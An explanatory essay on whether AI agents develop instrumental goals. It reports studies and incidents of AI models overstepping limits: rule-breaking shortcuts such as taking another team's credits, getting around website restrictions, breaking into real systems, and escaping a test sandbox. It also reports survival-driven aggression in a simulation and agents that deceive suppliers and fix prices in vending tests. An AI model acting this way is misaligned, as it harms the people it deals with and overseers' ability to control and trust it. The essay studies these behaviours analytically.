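The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each entry. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times under the standard instructions and once in the game version. Randomly shuffling those six attacks among the twelve trials would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time. The difference is suggestive, but confirming it would take a larger experiment.

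Masumori and Ikegami took the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the aggression faded when the model treated the situation as a game. The drop also fits the simpler explanation that the model continues whatever story its instructions suggest. An agent with a settled goal of staying alive would have just as much reason to attack in a game where it could die.

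In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but it complied in a third of trials when the path crossed a poison zone that would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Turning back meant giving up the treasure, so the agents that did so were not protecting themselves for the sake of their task, as the chess robot would. Masumori and Ikegami thought the models had picked up survival habits from human writing, a different source from the one Omohundro described.

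### Does more training make it worse?

If training a model towards a score produces instrumental goals, behaviour that serves those goals should become more common as training goes on. Alparslan and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released versions saved at many stages of training. The test used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The tasks cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained reasoning towards such behaviour.

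| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training with a checker | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in the training with a checker and later fell below its starting point. Thirteen tasks that produced such reasoning at the first stage no longer did at the end, and three others had begun to. The rate also fell overall in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

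The exact percentages are uncertain. A third model's judgments of the same responses matched GPT-4o's only 55 per cent of the time at step 200, though the figure was 88 per cent for the final version. The test also measures only what a model writes about a scenario. In addition, the checker rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, where seizing resources would rarely help, so training on long tasks in a realistic environment might have a different effect.

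### When the permitted route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured what models did instead of what they said. They gave ten models seven office-like jobs on a simulated computer, such as keeping a cloud service running on a limited budget. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut, and the shortcut broke the rules in most of the job's eight versions. In the cloud service job, for example, the model could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 trials.

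The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. By comparing versions of the same jobs, the researchers could work out what made the shortcut more common.

| Change to the job | Change in shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
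| Allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Allow the shortcut but make it useless, compared with allowing a useful one | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of cases from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. The models were also less likely to take a permitted shortcut once it stopped being useful. Both results support Omohundro's basic idea that systems take actions because they help with a goal. In 74 of the 83 cases the researchers confirmed from the records, the model had tried the official procedure first.

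However, the models didn't behave much like maximisers of a single score. A machine maximising only task completion would have taken the shortcut almost every time the official procedure was blocked, but these models took it in about 18 per cent of such trials. In one blocked version of the budget job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort out the accounts later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

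Two simple measures also reduced the shortcuts. The researchers repeated the blocked version of the three jobs where shortcuts were most common. Without either measure, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an official way to finish by reporting that the job was blocked.

### Told to make money

Running a business gives an agent a simple goal that it can pursue for months. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on the leaderboard, at $15,515. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at the same location.

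*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Arena test from July 2026. The models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Claude then matched the price, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish Claude.

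Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three newer models. Each started with $500 and ran the business alone six times. The models also played four Arena games against each other.

| Model | Average balance, alone | Average balance, Arena | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
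| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented past prices and misstated agreed terms |

All three of these models deceived their suppliers, though they did not fix prices together. The bank balance does not measure fair dealing, so this looks like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a machine sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out. The deception is also evidence against the hope that a model will read "make as much money as you can" as a decent person would. But the suppliers were simulated, and GPT-4o's behaviour in the Sugarscape study suggests that some models act differently when they take a situation to be a game.

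Andon Labs then let models run real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents think up their own companies and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) reported the first results in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

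All 15 businesses lost money. One that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89. It spent $65 per business on advertising and made no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. The test shows that an instruction to maximise profit doesn't make a model good at it. It doesn't show that the models would fail over a year, since new companies often lose money in their first three days.

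### Getting around restrictions on real websites

Some agents have caused trouble outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
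- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The detailed examples involved ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thought that clearer limits in the test instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

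More serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems on four occasions. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment that July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

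Persistence is close to what Omohundro predicted, since a restriction that blocks a task becomes one more problem to solve. It also matches the results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, where shortcuts became common once the official procedure stopped working. But the four kinds of incident in the October report are all ways to complete the task at hand. None involves gathering money or computers for later use, which a machine with an insatiable goal would have reason to do.

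### The machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave an early example of a harmless goal with terrible results. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, he suggested that a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job.

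In November 2026, an AI system helped to prove it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote in a statement, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the next day independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

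The proof did not require turning the Earth into computers, so the problem was not so hard that only a planet-sized machine could solve it, as a reader of Minsky's story might have assumed. The proof also shows that an AI system can contribute to a famous result without seizing anything.

Claude's role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute the thought experiment, which is about a machine that values nothing except the proof. Suppose such a machine has an 80 per cent chance of success with the computers it has and an 81 per cent chance with all the computers on Earth. If taking them carries no risk or penalty, it takes them. Claude was not in that position. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a joint effort in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial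 suggestion late in the argument.

An earlier failure may be more informative, because a machine that has just failed has the most to gain from more computers. Anthropic had previously asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a related new result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. In the October incidents, Claude instead responded to obstacles by getting around them. We can't tell from one good outcome on one problem which response is more typical.

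### Coherent preferences or a hot mess?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models acquire coherent preferences as they get larger. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single utility function more closely. If this is right, Omohundro's picture of a utility maximiser may describe future models better than present ones.

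A 2026 study from Anthropic described the failures of AI models as more of a "hot mess". It separated errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts, and found that the varying errors made up a larger share of the total when models reasoned for longer. For example, a model meant to keep a level at 100 might end at 150 in every run, as though it had the wrong target. If it instead ended at 50 in half the runs and 150 in the other half, its errors would be just as large, but its average would be exactly right and no single wrong target would explain them.

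Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, gave reasons to expect the second pattern. A language model keeps no memory between conversations unless someone supplies it, its answers are partly random, and small changes in a prompt's wording can alter them greatly. Adding notes from earlier conversations helps, but whoever selects or shortens the notes can change the goals the agent seems to have. Perrier and Bennett concluded that we should measure whether such an agent stays the same over time before treating it as having stable goals.

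Much of the behavioural evidence fits this reading. One added sentence seems to have changed GPT-4o's response to starvation, and GPT-4o mini handled two levels well before it lost control of one. But the errors weren't all random. Models took shortcuts more often when the shortcuts were useful, and in September 2026 all three models on Vending-Bench deceived suppliers when only money counted. A model can respond to incentives in this way without a lasting goal of its own, because the instruction supplies the goal each time.

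Coherent preferences can have a limit. Someone who always prefers two cups of coffee to one, and one to three, is consistent and wants only two. A model's pairwise choices would support a prediction of unlimited resource-gathering only if they showed that it always prefers more of something and its actions matched those choices.

An incoherent agent can still do harm. If an agent does something harmful in one task out of a thousand, at random, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tasks. Incoherence does make an agent less likely to carry out a plan that takes years and depends on every step serving the same end, such as building a swarm of solar collectors. That protection may weaken, because customers want agents that can pursue a goal consistently. Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2 to measure this ability, and the average balance rose from $9,619 for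 GPT-5.6 Sol to $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. The trend is uneven, since Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5.
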